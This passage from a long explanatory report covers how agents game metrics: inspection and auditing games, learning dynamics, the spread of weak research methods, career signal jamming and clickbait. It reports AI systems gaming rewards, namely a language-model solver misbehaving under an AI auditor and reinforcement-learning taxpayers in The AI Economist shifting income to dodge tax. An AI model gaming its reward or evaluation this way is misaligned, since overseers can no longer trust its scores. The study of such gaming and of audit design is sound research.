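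The auditor's reward may rise with the penalty. In the model by Kolokoltsov and colleagues, the auditor keeps the fine, but loses an amount equal to the offender's profit when an offence goes undetected. With the numbers above, catching a gamer is then worth p to the auditor, and the equilibrium rate of gaming falls from 83% at a penalty of 6 to 20% at a penalty of 25.

Audits may also miss gaming. If they catch only 80% of it, the equilibrium rate of gaming at a penalty of 25 rises from 50% to 62.5%. At a penalty of 6, the expected punishment is 4.8, less than the gain of 5, so the agent games even if it faces an audit every time. Raising the penalty to 6.25 helps, but raising it further has no effect on gaming.

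Often an audit does not settle whether the agent gamed. A teacher who drills pupils on last year's questions may call it revision, and an auditor who accuses honest staff may face appeals. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, include such a cost in a version of the game where one AI system solves problems and another audits it. In equilibrium, the rate of misbehaviour is

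(audit cost + false-positive cost) / (reward for a catch + false-positive cost)

If auditing honest work costs the auditor an extra 5 in disputes, gaming in the example rises from 50% to 67%. Mistaken penalties also weaken deterrence, because deterrence depends on how much gaming raises the agent's risk of a penalty above its risk when honest. At a penalty of 25, if audits punish 80% of gaming but also 30% of honest work, the principal has to audit 40% of rounds to make gaming unprofitable, instead of 20%.

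The paradox disappears if the principal fixes the audit rate in advance. If she audits 30% of rounds whatever the audits find, the agent always games at a penalty of 6 and never at 25. Because the audit rate is now part of a fixed contract, a no-regret learner eventually stops gaming at the higher penalty. But an auditor paid only for catching gaming would then lose 1.5 a round, so the principal has to pay for audits that find nothing.

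*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) studies an inspector who has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a larger number of periods, and an agent who can count them. The inspector gains by committing to a plan in advance. The plan still has to be unpredictable, since an agent that has seen the final inspection knows it won't be inspected in the remaining periods.

### One cycle of gaming and auditing

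At the equilibrium, both sides are indifferent between their actions, so neither has a positive reason to keep to the required probabilities. Whether learners get there depends on how they learn. In the replicator dynamics, agents and auditors form two large populations, and a behaviour spreads in proportion to its payoff advantage. Let x now be the share of agents that game and y the share of auditors that check. Leaving out constants that set the speed, the equations are

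dx/dt = x(1 − x)(g − py)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(rx − k)

Suppose both shares start at 50% and the penalty is 25. The shares then pass through four turning points before returning to the start.

| Gaming | Auditing | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Gaming does not pay, so it falls, and auditing begins to fall too |
| 11% | 20% | Audits find too little, so auditing keeps falling, and gaming begins to recover |
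| 50% | 4% | Gaming keeps rising, and auditing begins to recover |
| 89% | 20% | Audits pay well, so auditing keeps rising, and gaming begins to fall |

A principal who raised the penalty to 25 would think she had nearly solved the problem if she checked the results near the second turning point, but would think she had made it worse if she checked at the fourth.

The average of x over a full cycle is still exactly 50%. The logarithm of y/(1 − y) changes at the rate rx − k and ends the cycle where it began, so rx − k averages zero and x averages k/r. By the same argument, auditing averages g/p.

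A larger penalty can widen the cycle, which is the opposite of what the principal wants. From the same starting point, gaming moves between 25% and 75% at a penalty of 6, and between 11% and 89% at a penalty of 25. Ishikawa and Fontanari find the same pattern in their model, where a very large penalty brings the peak close to 100%.

They call these orbits stable limit cycles, but their analysis shows that the orbits are neutral. A quantity calculated from x and y stays constant along each orbit, as energy does for a frictionless pendulum. A disturbance moves the system to another orbit, where it remains. Gaming is stable in the sense that it always comes back, but no particular level of gaming or size of cycle is stable.

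### How the outcome depends on the learning rule

Multiplicative weights changes both shares in steps, whereas the replicator dynamics change them continuously. Each step overshoots slightly, so the cycle grows. With a learning speed of 0.1, a penalty of 25 and the same starting point, gaming falls to 5.5% after 6 rounds, rises to 97.6% after 24 and falls to 0.2% after 36, before rising again. Smaller steps slow this growth, but a suitable measure of the distance from equilibrium still increases every round.

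*Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) describes the same behaviour in zero-sum games, where strategies updated by multiplicative weights move towards the extremes and fluctuate there, even if the only equilibrium is fully mixed. The result carries over to the inspection game, which becomes zero-sum when the auditor's payoffs are multiplied by p/r and amounts that depend only on the other side's action are added. The added amounts do not affect learning, and the multiplication changes only the auditor's learning speed. Randomness does not prevent this movement either. In *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021), the averages approach equilibrium while the strategies still go to the extremes.

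Correct theorems about average play can therefore be of little use to the principal in predicting next month's play. *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with No Regret Learning* (2020) shows that in two-action competitive games such as this one, average play reaches the mixed equilibrium whenever both sides use no-regret algorithms. Low swap regret protected agents from a manipulative principal, but it does not stop the cycles. *Evolutionary Dynamics and Φ-Regret Minimization in Games* (2021) proves that the replicator dynamics minimise even a strong form of swap regret in two-action games with a single mixed equilibrium.

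A small change to the algorithm can shrink the cycles. Optimistic multiplicative weights uses the latest payoffs as a forecast of the next ones, so each side starts to adjust before it overshoots. *Stability and Convergence of Optimistic Exponential Weights with Asymmetric Step Sizes* (2026) proves that this method converges in zero-sum games if the product of the two learning speeds is small enough. The speeds can differ, as the disguised zero-sum game requires. For the example with a penalty of 25, the condition holds at learning speeds up to about 0.05, and the paper's simulations suggest that somewhat faster learning also converges.

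However, *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) reports that the method can converge arbitrarily slowly in the worst cases, so no single guarantee on speed covers all zero-sum games. The convergence results also assume that each side knows the average payoff of every action, while a real auditor learns only from the files she opens. Even if the method converges quickly, gaming still settles at 50%.

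### Learners that keep exploring

Reinforcement learners usually keep trying actions that have done badly. Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*, study Q-learning, in which a learner keeps a score for each action and gives older payoffs less weight. The learner chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(score/T), where T is the exploration rate. At T = 0 the model reduces to the replicator dynamics and the cycles persist. If both sides explore, and both start out using both actions, play converges exponentially fast to a single point called a quantal response equilibrium.

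In the inspection game, that point solves

x = 1 / (1 + exp(−(g − py)/T)) and y = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rx − k)/T))

Leonardos and colleagues also simulate a two-player game in which only one side explores, and the cycles still die out. The table applies their equations to the example.

| Who explores | Exploration rate | Gaming at p = 6 | Gaming at p = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.1 | 52% | 49% |
| Both | 1 | 61% | 37% |
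| Auditors only | 1 | 66% | 36% |
| Auditors only | 4 | 100% | 0% |

The penalty now affects gaming, because exploration pulls the auditing rate towards 50%. If the penalty is more than twice the gain, auditors would otherwise check less than half the time (20% at a penalty of 25), so exploration makes them check more and agents game less. If it is less than twice the gain, auditors would otherwise check more than half the time (83% at a penalty of 6), so exploration makes them check less and agents game more.

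In the bottom row, gaming disappears at the larger penalty because auditors keep checking at random even when they find nothing. At an exploration rate of 4, they still audit 22% of the time when nobody games, just above the 20% needed for deterrence. These random audits deter gaming as a fixed audit budget would, although nobody has committed to one.

These convergence results cover groups of agents as well as pairs, but only if the game is zero-sum after rescaling. *Beyond Strict Competition* (2023) extends them approximately to games close to zero-sum, where Q-learning ends up in a region around the quantal response equilibrium, even with noisy payoffs. The region shrinks as the game gets closer to zero-sum or the agents explore more.

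### Adjusting the rewards during learning

Agarwal and colleagues respond to the lack of a stable equilibrium by changing the rewards as the two sides learn. In their model, an ideal state with good behaviour and no audits is never an equilibrium, because an agent would gain by misbehaving. But AI systems in training change their behaviour gradually, so a controller that adjusts the rewards often enough might hold them near the ideal state.

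One experiment used two copies of a small language model, a solver that wrote programs and a second model that looked for bugs. A controller chose among eight sets of rewards and updated its choice after each block of training. The share of samples in which the solver submitted a wrong answer instead of abstaining fell from 62% to 29%, while under fixed rewards it stayed at about 60%.

This shows that the choice of rewards matters but is weak evidence about auditing cycles. Each method had one training run, and the researchers did not test whether fixed rewards made the two systems cycle. On a second set of programming tasks, the adaptive method again gave fewer wrong answers than fixed rewards, but it solved fewer tasks because it abstained more often.

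### What chance does in small populations

The replicator equations describe very large populations. In small ones, chance can wipe out a behaviour when the cycle makes it rare. Ishikawa and Fontanari simulate 1,000 agents and 100 auditors. At each step, one agent and one auditor each compare their latest payoff with that of a randomly chosen peer. If the peer earned more, they copy the peer's behaviour with a probability proportional to the difference. Once everyone in a population behaves the same way, copying cannot bring back other behaviours, so the cycles end.

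For a fixed gain from gaming, gaming almost always dies out if the penalty is very large or only slightly larger than the gain. It is most likely to take over when the penalty is between these extremes.

When the penalty is very large, caught agents switch to honesty almost at once, while auditors change slowly. Gaming therefore falls close to zero before auditing has dropped much, and chance removes the last gamers. When the penalty is very light, gaming is unprofitable only if nearly all auditors check. The cycle then passes close to 100% auditing, and chance removes the last auditor who does not check, after which gaming can't survive.

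When there are far fewer auditors than agents, the outcome depends on the initial share of gaming, not on the penalty. If that share is above k/r, auditing is profitable and quickly spreads to every auditor, so gaming dies out. If it is below k/r, auditing dies out first and gaming takes over. With the numbers used here, a population that starts with 70% gaming would end with none, and one that starts with 30% would end with 100%.

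This result depends on how the simulation schedules chances to switch. One agent and one auditor get a chance to switch at each step, so each of 100 auditors gets ten times as many chances as each of 1,000 agents. A real audit department does not learn faster just because it is small. Ishikawa and Fontanari also warn that chance has too much influence in their smallest case, which has only two auditors, for a clean explanation.

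### If an extinct behaviour can return

A behaviour that dies out in these simulations never returns, but only because agents and auditors do nothing except imitate. Ishikawa and Fontanari's stability analysis shows that each of the four end states would break down if someone tried a missing behaviour. If nobody games and nobody audits, an agent who started gaming would profit. If nobody games and everyone audits, an auditor who stopped would save the cost of auditing. If everyone games and nobody audits, an auditor who started would collect the reward every time.

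Suppose that gaming and auditing have both died out among 1,000 agents. If each agent has one chance per round to revise its behaviour, and tries gaming at random on one in every 10,000 chances, a new gamer appears about once every ten rounds. By the replicator equation with a penalty of 25, gaming would then spread from one agent to half the population in about 28 rounds if auditing did not resume, so its disappearance may be only temporary.

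Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, report that imitation accounts for about 62% of strategic choices in experiments and leaves up to 38% of changes unexplained. They also point out that the imitation rule requires people to know what others do and what others earn, but people usually see only what others do. Many reinforcement learners choose a random action with some fixed probability, so no behaviour dies out.

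The result for light penalties depends most on imitation. Among learners that explore, the light penalty of 6 in the earlier table leads to more gaming than the penalty of 25. There may be other reasons to prefer mild penalties. In *A double-edged sword*, an evolutionary model where punishers give up some of their own payoff, a mixture of light and moderate punishers can hold crime down better than uniform punishment. The moderate punishers reduce what criminals gain, and the light ones survive because they give up less.

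The result for heavy penalties has a different weakness. Ishikawa and Fontanari scale both populations' switching probabilities by the largest payoff difference in the whole game. A very large penalty therefore makes auditors slow to switch, even though it doesn't change their own payoffs. With 0.1 auditors per agent, payoffs of g = 4, k = 1 and r = 4, and a penalty of 400, gaming in the replicator equations falls below one in a billion when both sides start at 50%. If each population's switching probabilities are instead scaled by its own largest payoff difference, gaming never falls below about 6%. Among 1,000 agents, that is about 60 gamers, too many to disappear easily by chance.

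### When there are not enough sanctions to go round

In the inspection game, more gaming leads to more audits, which then reduce gaming. But if the principal can punish only a fixed number of agents, more gaming lowers each gamer's risk of punishment. Mark Kleiman and Beau Kilmer analysed this case in *The Dynamics of Deterrence* (2009), and Kleiman explained it with a two-person example in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009).

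Al and Bob can each obey a rule at a cost of $10 or break it and risk a $15 penalty. The enforcer can punish only one of them per round. If both break the rule, each expects to pay $7.50, so neither wants to obey. If one obeys, the other would certainly pay $15 for breaking it, so he obeys too. So the same people under the same rule can settle into breaking it often or rarely, perhaps because of chance events early on.

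With a second sanction available, both would obey and the enforcer would punish nobody. She can get the same result with one sanction by announcing that if both break the rule, she will punish Al. Al then obeys, so Bob would be certain to be punished if he broke the rule, and he obeys too.

The same arithmetic works for larger groups. Suppose 100 agents face these costs and the principal can punish 20 of them a round. If she picks gamers at random, gaming pays whenever more than 30 agents do it. If all 100 do it, she needs at least 67 sanctions a round to stop them. She can instead start with a group of 20 and punish every member who games. Once they are honest, she adds the next 20, but still punishes anyone in the first group who games again before punishing others. After four groups, only 20 gamers remain, and each faces certain punishment. Kleiman and Kilmer call this approach dynamic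 concentration and find that it works better if the principal warns agents first.

High violation in this model is stable gaming in the full sense, since it returns after a small disturbance. But a large enough temporary increase in sanctions can end it for good. Once the number of gamers falls below 30, the normal 20 sanctions are enough to keep it low. In the inspection game, by contrast, auditors would audit less as gaming fell, and gaming would rise again.

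Al's reasoning depends on foresight, since he has to predict what Bob will do. Kleiman's later book instead uses a learning model, which samil (2026) turned into a small program in *Crime - punishment simulator*. A probation officer can punish at most eight violators a week. Each probationer becomes more likely to break the rule after getting away with it and less likely after a sanction. Concentrating enforcement on a target group works well with such learners because members of the group never get away with a violation. Under random enforcement, when many people break the rule, most violations go unpunished and reinforce the habit. Kleiman (2005), in *When Brute Force Fails*, adds that offenders may not notice even a large change in their risk of punishment unless someone tells them.

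The model assumes that the enforcer sees every violation and is limited only in how many it can punish. Gaming a metric is usually harder to see. If the principal has to audit to find it and can audit 20 out of 100 agents at random, each gamer's risk of being audited is 20% however many others game, so there is no tipping point. Concentrating the audits can sometimes still help. Kolokoltsov and colleagues cite a result by Avenhaus and Kilgour for one inspector and two possible violators. If each extra hour of inspection adds more to the chance of detection than the last, the inspector should pick one of the two at random and spend all her time on that one. If each extra hour adds less, she should divide her time between them.

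## Competition among agents judged by the same metric

The agents in the last section copied peers who earned more, but one agent's reward did not reduce another's. Many rewards are limited, such as a university post with a hundred applicants or a platform's next recommended video, so what an agent gets depends on how its score compares with its rivals'. Gaming can then spread even if no agent changes its behaviour, because the agents who game win the posts and train the next generation.

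### When the share of gamers grows

Suppose that a share x of agents game the metric and the rest work. In each generation some agents leave, and newcomers adopt the methods of agents who did well. If a gamer has w_G successors on average and a worker has w_W, the share of gamers in the next generation, x′, satisfies

x′ / (1 − x′) = (w_G / w_W) · x / (1 − x)

The share grows whenever w_G is larger than w_W. (The replicator dynamics are the continuous version of this rule.)

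If an agent's number of successors depends only on its score, the effort behind that score doesn't affect selection. In the three-action job from the first section, a worker passes every test and a gamer passes half of them. At a bonus of 1/2, an agent that learns from its own payoffs ends up gaming, because gaming takes so much less effort. But agents that copy high scorers end up working, because they see how often others pass but not how much effort they spend.

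Effort matters again when it takes up time. Suppose the effort levels in that job are fractions of a day, and each agent repeats the job as often as it can. A worker needs half a day per test and gets 2 passes a day. A gamer needs a sixth of a day per test, so it takes 6 tests a day and gets 3 passes. A gamer now has 1.5 times as many successors as a worker.

The principal can respond by making part of the reward depend on true value. Let λ be the weight on true value and 1 − λ the weight on passes. A worker produces 2 passes and 2 units of value a day, so its reward is always 2. A gamer's reward is 3(1 − λ).

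| Weight on true value (λ) | Successors per gamer, relative to a worker | What happens to gamers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | Grow from 1% to a majority in 12 generations |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | Grow from 1% to a majority in 26 generations |
| 1/3 | 1 | Stay at their current share |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | Shrink from 50% to 1% in 16 generations |

In general, gamers spread if 1 − λ times their lead in score exceeds λ times the workers' lead in true value. If λ is too small, gamers still spread, but more slowly. With λ at 0.2, their share after ten generations is 6% instead of 37%, and a principal who looked then would probably conclude that the reform had worked.

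### The spread of weak research methods

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, apply this logic to laboratories that compete by publishing. Their model has 100 labs testing hypotheses, 10% of which are true. A lab can publish a new finding only if it is positive. Each lab has a level of effort, meaning care in design and analysis. More effort reduces false positives but makes each study take longer.

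In each round, one of the older labs closes. The model then draws ten labs at random, and the one with the most accumulated credit founds a new lab, which inherits the parent lab's methods with small random changes. No lab cheats or adjusts its methods to get ahead.

The table shows the results of the model's formulas at the starting and lowest possible levels of effort, assuming labs detect 80% of true effects in both cases.

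| | Starting effort | Lowest effort |
|---|---|---|
| Studies per round | 0.63 | 1 |
| False positive rate | 5% | 67% |
| Papers per round | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| True findings per round | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Share of papers that are false | 36% | 88% |

A careless lab publishes almost nine times as much as a careful one, so effort falls to its minimum. The careless lab also makes more true discoveries, because it runs more studies and this version of the model assumes that hasty work never causes a lab to miss a real effect. But there are now 7.5 false findings for each true one, and readers can't tell which are which.

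Smaldino and McElreath also tested whether replication could stop the decline, and chose conditions that favoured it. Labs could always publish a replication, and a lab whose finding failed to replicate lost a hundred times what the paper had earned. Effort still collapsed, and even when half of all studies were replications, the decline only slowed.

This happens because selection depends on the highest scores rather than the average. Suppose an honest agent scores 2, a gamer scores 3 if undetected and −100 if caught, and 10% of gamers are caught. Gamers then have a mean score of −7.3. But if 1% of agents game and each newcomer copies the highest scorer among ten agents drawn at random, nearly 9% of newcomers copy a gamer. To keep rare gamers from spreading, the principal would have to catch more than 90% of them. Promotion contests, such as those among Chinese officials covered in a later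 section, also reward the highest scores.

Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the model from its written description and confirmed the main result. They also found a coding error in the original, which had reported that labs' own replication rate rose slowly to about 8%. In the corrected model, it rises to nearly 100% and then falls again. At the starting level of effort, only one new hypothesis in eight gives a publishable result, so labs earn more credit on average from replications, which are always publishable, even though each earns half as much credit. Once labs are careless enough to get positive results most of the time, new findings earn more credit. Labs replicated because it was an easy way to publish, and the replications themselves were careless.

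The evidence that real science has drifted this way is mixed. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences between 1960 and 2011. On average, studies had a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve over the period despite repeated calls for larger samples. That fits a system that rewards weak methods, but power would have declined if the field were still drifting, and it did not.

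The model predicts that researchers will produce papers faster, but they do not seem to be doing so, even though longer publication lists once looked like further support for the model. Leibel (2026), in *More Papers, Not More Output*, examined the records of early-career researchers at Western institutions in five fields. Those who started publishing in 2011–2014 had 22% to 46% more papers after ten years than those who started in 1996–1999, but their papers also had 39% to 62% more authors. When Leibel divided credit for each paper among its co-authors, the later group's output was between 9% lower and 8% higher, depending on the field. Researchers may be raising their counts by sharing papers among more co-authors, although larger teams may also reflect harder research. The study did not measure rigour, which could have fallen while output stayed flat.

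### Ways to slow or reverse the drift

In Smaldino and McElreath's model, effort does not help a lab publish. *The natural selection of good science* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2020) instead assumes that a careful lab also chooses better hypotheses, for example by working out a theory first, and that true hypotheses are more likely to give positive results.

This creates two stable outcomes, one at the lowest effort and one at high effort. Suppose that 1% of a lab's hypotheses are true at the lowest effort (e = 1) and up to 25% at high effort, and that careful testing cuts false positives to 4%. Suppose also that effort slows research as in the 2016 model and never causes a lab to miss a real effect. The paper's formulas then give 1 publication per round at the lowest effort, 0.18 at e = 1.7 and 0.21 at e = 7. If a careful lab slightly reduces its effort, it tests hypotheses that are less likely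 to be true, still rejects most of them, and publishes less, so selection favors staying careful.

The safeguard is weak, however. A lab that checked nothing would publish nearly five times as much as the careful one, and only a dip in output at intermediate levels of checking prevents a gradual decline in standards. The result depends on new labs differing only slightly from their parents. A new lab that dropped all standards at once would take over.

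Stewart and Plotkin also find that effortless access to good hypotheses does not help, since careless labs benefit too. Replication alone fails in their model, as in the original, but replication combined with theory can shift a field towards careful work. Somebody has to impose replication, because labs do very little of it when left to choose.

*Open science and modified funding lotteries* (Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens, 2019) models reforms that funders and journals could make while universities keep hiring by publication count. Labs in the model need grants to run studies. Awarding grants by lottery slows the decline in research quality but doesn't prevent it, because hiring still favours prolific labs and a lottery does nothing to offset that. A lottery that excludes labs with false positive rates above 30% does much better, and in many cases cuts the share of findings that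 are false by 60%. Reserving about a fifth of grants for the most rigorous labs also helps, at least when grants are small.

Publishing negative results makes labs more careful only if those results count for almost as much as positive ones. If journals accept 90% of negative results, a lab with a 5% false positive rate publishes 91% of its studies, and one that calls nearly everything positive publishes almost all of them. That small lead is enough for selection to favor the less careful lab. Similarly, better peer review keeps false findings out of journals but doesn't make labs more careful unless it is nearly perfect.

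The successful reforms all require the funder to know at least roughly how rigorous a lab is. This knowledge corresponds to the weight on true value in the first example. A funder who estimated rigour with a checklist would give labs a second metric to game. The model also drops the assumption that rigour takes time, and Smaldino and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes the reforms look better than they are.

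Other work changes who competes with whom. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* argues that scientists compete less when they have a stake in one another's results. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) considers both authors and reviewers who adapt, and studies when reviewers' choices reinforce what authors do.

### Agents that care about the goal

The labs in these models have no motives, but most scientists, teachers and doctors want to do their jobs well. *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (Braganza, 2019) finds that this motivation can stop the drift partway, although the title calls corruption inevitable. The revised version, *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (2022), reaches the same conclusion.

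The model represents each agent's practice as a direction, given by an angle θ. When θ is zero, the agent aims purely at the metric, and when θ equals φ, it aims purely at the goal. With effort e, the agent adds e · cos θ to its score and e · cos(φ − θ) to true value. If φ is 45°, effort aimed purely at the metric still yields 71% as much true value as effort aimed at the goal. If φ is 90°, effort aimed purely at the metric adds no true value, and at larger angles it reduces true value.

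Each agent inherits a practice and chooses how much effort to make. Agents get some satisfaction from producing true value, and they also want their score to stay above a survival threshold, which depends on everyone else's scores. Agents below the threshold may be replaced by a newcomer, who copies a successful agent's practice with small random changes.

Without the satisfaction from true value, practices drift towards the metric. With it, they settle at an intermediate angle. A simplified version shows why. Suppose an agent gains g for each unit of true value and k for each unit of score, and effort costs it e²/2. The practice with the highest score then satisfies

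tan 2θ = g · sin φ / (k + g · cos φ)

When g and k are both 1 and φ is 45°, this gives an angle of 11.25°. An agent that aims purely at the metric scores 4% lower, because it gets less satisfaction from its work and so puts in less effort. Selecting agents by score therefore preserves a little concern for the goal.

The strength of competition does not appear in this formula. Consistent with this, practices in Braganza's simulations drift faster when a larger share of agents fall below the threshold, but end up in about the same place. Strong competition also leads agents who see no chance of winning to give up. Over 100 rounds, agents without the extra motive produced the most true value when about 60% of them were below the threshold. In long runs with the motive, true value was highest when about 20% were below it.

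The quality of the metric and the strength of the agents' own motivation are therefore what limits the drift. Letting agents choose their practices as well as their effort roughly doubled the final angle. Braganza gives every agent the same fixed motivation, so the model cannot show whether competition would gradually drive out the people who care most.

### Gaming that fools nobody

Nobody in the selection models corrects the score for gaming. The logic of Bengt Holmström's model of career concerns, in which employers make this correction perfectly, shows how gaming can continue even then.

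Suppose an agent's score is the sum of its talent, hidden inflation and luck. Employers compete for the agent, so its next wage equals their best estimate of its talent. They cannot see the inflation, but they can work out how much a sensible agent would add and subtract that from the score. If the result is higher than their previous estimate of the agent's talent, they raise the estimate by a fraction K of the difference.

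An extra unit of inflation therefore raises the next wage by K. If inflating the score by an amount a costs the agent a²/2, and the agent cares only about its next wage, it chooses a = K. When K is 0.5, the agent inflates its score by 0.5, which costs it 0.125. Employers subtract 0.5, so on average its wage matches its talent. Everyone would be better off without the inflation, but if one agent stopped, employers would still subtract 0.5 and conclude that it was less talented. Its wage would fall by 0.25, which is twice the 0.125 it saved.

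Economists call this signal jamming. In Holmström's version, the hidden action is effort, which is useful to employers. Jeremy Stein's 1989 model of company earnings is closer to gaming. Managers who care about today's share price raise current profits by giving up larger profits later. Investors expect this and price the shares correctly, but a company that stopped would appear to have had a bad year.

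Score inflation by these agents is stable gaming in the full sense. They would not learn to stop through trial and error, because any agent that inflates less sees its wage fall. Even if they all stopped together and employers gradually learned to take scores at face value, inflating would still raise an agent's wage, so agents would start doing it again.

Score inflation fades over a career, however, as employers become surer of an agent's talent, so beginners have the most reason to game the metric. If talent and luck have equal variance, K, the weight employers give the newest score, is 1/2 for the first score, 1/3 for the second and 1/11 for the tenth, and inflation shrinks with it.

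### Creators who compete for engagement

A creator on an online platform may produce both better work and more clickbait. In *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024), each creator chooses a level of quality and a level of gaming, such as sensational headlines. Both raise engagement, but gaming takes less effort. Users enjoy quality and dislike gaming, and they leave if the content is worse for them than doing something else. The platform shows each user the most engaging item that the user would accept.

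If users are all alike and gaming the metric takes some effort, higher-quality content also has more clickbait. A creator who wants more engagement first adds clickbait, because it takes little effort. Once any more clickbait would drive users away, the creator can add more only by improving the content enough to keep them.

In a simple example, two creators compete for one user. A unit of quality costs 1 and a unit of gaming costs k. The user's benefit is 1 plus quality minus gaming. The paper's formulas give the following averages for what the user sees.

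| Cost of gaming (k) | Gaming | Quality | User's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.51 | 0.52 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 1.06 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.27 |

When gaming takes more effort, quality falls, because creators put more of their limited effort into gaming and have less left for the content. Immorlica and colleagues therefore suggest that platforms might publish their ranking rules, so that creators waste less effort working out how to game them. But in this example, making gaming easier leaves the user worse off, because the extra clickbait outweighs the gain in quality. Once gaming takes more effort than improving quality, creators stop gaming altogether and quality jumps back to 0.67.

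The user would get a benefit of 1 if the platform picked items at random, because creators would then have no reason to invest in quality or gaming. Engagement ranking gives the user less than that at every value of k in the table. This comparison assumes that users are alike. When they differ in their tolerance for gaming, engagement ranking sometimes beats random choice. In other cases with varied users, the platform would get more engagement by ranking on quality.

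Immorlica and colleagues also tested the link between quality and gaming on tweets that 1,730 people had rated. They measured gaming by how angry the tweet's author seemed and quality by the number of favourites. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13 in the platform's engagement-based feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. This is consistent with the theory but is a weak test of it, because favourites are a form of engagement and angry tweets may get more of them without being any better.

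### What competition competes away

Competition has a different effect on gaming in each of these models, depending on which of the three senses of "competed away" applies.

| Model | Does gaming disappear? | Does its profit disappear? | Does the metric stop misleading people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaldino and McElreath | No, it spreads to every lab | Yes, once every lab does it, because the number of labs is fixed | No, hiring still follows paper counts |
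| Stewart and Plotkin, careful outcome | Largely | Small lapses do not pay, but dropping all standards would | Largely, because few false hypotheses pass |
| Braganza | No, the drift stops partway | Partly, because higher scores raise the threshold for everyone | No, agents know better but selection follows the score |
| Career concerns | No, though it fades with experience | Yes, wages match talent and the cost remains | Yes |
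| Immorlica and colleagues, identical users | No | Yes, creators spend as much as they expect to win | Yes, users know what they are getting |

In most of these cases, competition eliminates the gains from gaming the metric, but agents keep doing it because any agent that stops alone falls behind.

So far agents have mostly been competing for rewards. Competition among principals for agents can have the opposite effect. In the three-action job, would-be agents who compete for one post bid the bonus down until it rewards gaming, as in the first section. If several principals compete for one agent instead, they bid the bonus up from 2/3 towards 1, and the agent works. A principal who offered 1/2 would pay for worthless passes and lose money until she changed the contract or went out of business. (A later section covers an experiment on competition and the ratchet effect.)

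That correction works only if the principal bears the loss. A university department whose funding depends on its publication count gains by hiring a prolific author regardless of the papers' quality, so competition among departments raises the reward for a high publication count. Braganza makes a related point. Economists often assume that market competition eliminates firms with bad incentive schemes, but a country's whole academic system has no obvious competitor that could put it out of business.

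## Experiments with artificial agents trained by reinforcement

The models of competition in the last section show what follows from an assumed rule for how behaviour spreads. Researchers can also build agents, reward them by a metric and record what they learn. These agents are usually neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights, and reinforcement changes those weights. The experimenter sees every action, can often measure true value directly and, unlike a school or firm, can rerun the same history under another rule.

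### Taxpayers and a tax planner that learn together

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) simulates a small economy of four or ten agents. The agents move around a grid, collect wood and stone, trade with one another and build houses. A house earns its builder 10 to 30 coins, depending on the builder's skill. Each run lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of a year, a planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets. At the end of the year, each agent pays its tax and gets back an equal share of the total collected.

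The agents learn to raise their own utility, which rises with coins and falls with labour, while the planner learns to raise social welfare, which in one version is total income multiplied by a measure of equality. The planner observes the agents' incomes and trades but not their skill. When either side changes its behaviour, the other's best strategy changes too, so training can easily become unstable. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the agents without taxes first, then exposed them to nearly random tax rates, and gradually let the planner optimise those rates.

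This preparation largely removes the lag that kept mean-based agents gaming after the contract changed. The agents' network receives the current tax rates as an input, so it can learn a separate response to each schedule and does not have to unlearn an old one when the rates change. The agents also update their weights ten times as often as the planner does, which in effect makes the planner the leader, by the argument of Zrnic and colleagues.

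Under these conditions, the agents learned to game the tax. The tax is a sanction based on a metric, here the income an agent earns in one year. Agents with high incomes learned to shift work between years so that more of their income fell into brackets with low rates. This saves money only if rates fall somewhere as income rises, as they did in the planner's schedule. Its highest rates applied to income between 39 and 160 coins, and its lowest to income just below and just above that range.

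Suppose a simplified schedule of this shape taxes income between 40 and 160 coins at 60% and the rest at 10%. An agent that earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 152 in tax. If it earns 40 in the first year and 280 in the second, its total income is the same but it pays only 92. If the rate were instead 10% up to 160 coins and 60% above, shifting income this way would raise its tax from 32 to 92.

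Zheng and colleagues measured the gaming by comparing the tax that agents paid over the ten years with the tax they would have owed on the same total income spread evenly. The agents were still saving tax this way at the end of training. They did not do so under a schedule modelled on the US federal income tax, whose rates never fall as income rises.

The planner could have ended the gaming with tax rates that rose with income, but its own schedule produced more welfare even with the gaming. It also outperformed the Saez tax, a standard formula for the best tax rates in a one-period economy. With four agents, the planner's schedule did better by over 8% on a measure that gives more weight to the utility of poorer agents, and by over 12% on equality times total income. With ten agents, the gains were 2% and 8.6%. The gaming persisted for much the same reason as in one of Li and colleagues'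 models, where the principal tolerates some gaming because preventing it would leave the principal worse off.

Some of the planner's gain over the Saez formula is unrelated to gaming. The formula assumes that one agent's response to tax rates doesn't affect the others, but in this economy a skilled builder who faces a higher rate buys less wood and stone, which lowers the incomes of the agents that gather them. The formula also needs an estimate of how strongly incomes respond to tax rates. A standard estimate from the agents' behaviour was 0.87, but the formula worked best with a value of about 3. Zheng and colleagues used the best value in their comparison, so a poor estimate does not explain the planner's lead.

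### The same tax with slightly different taxpayers

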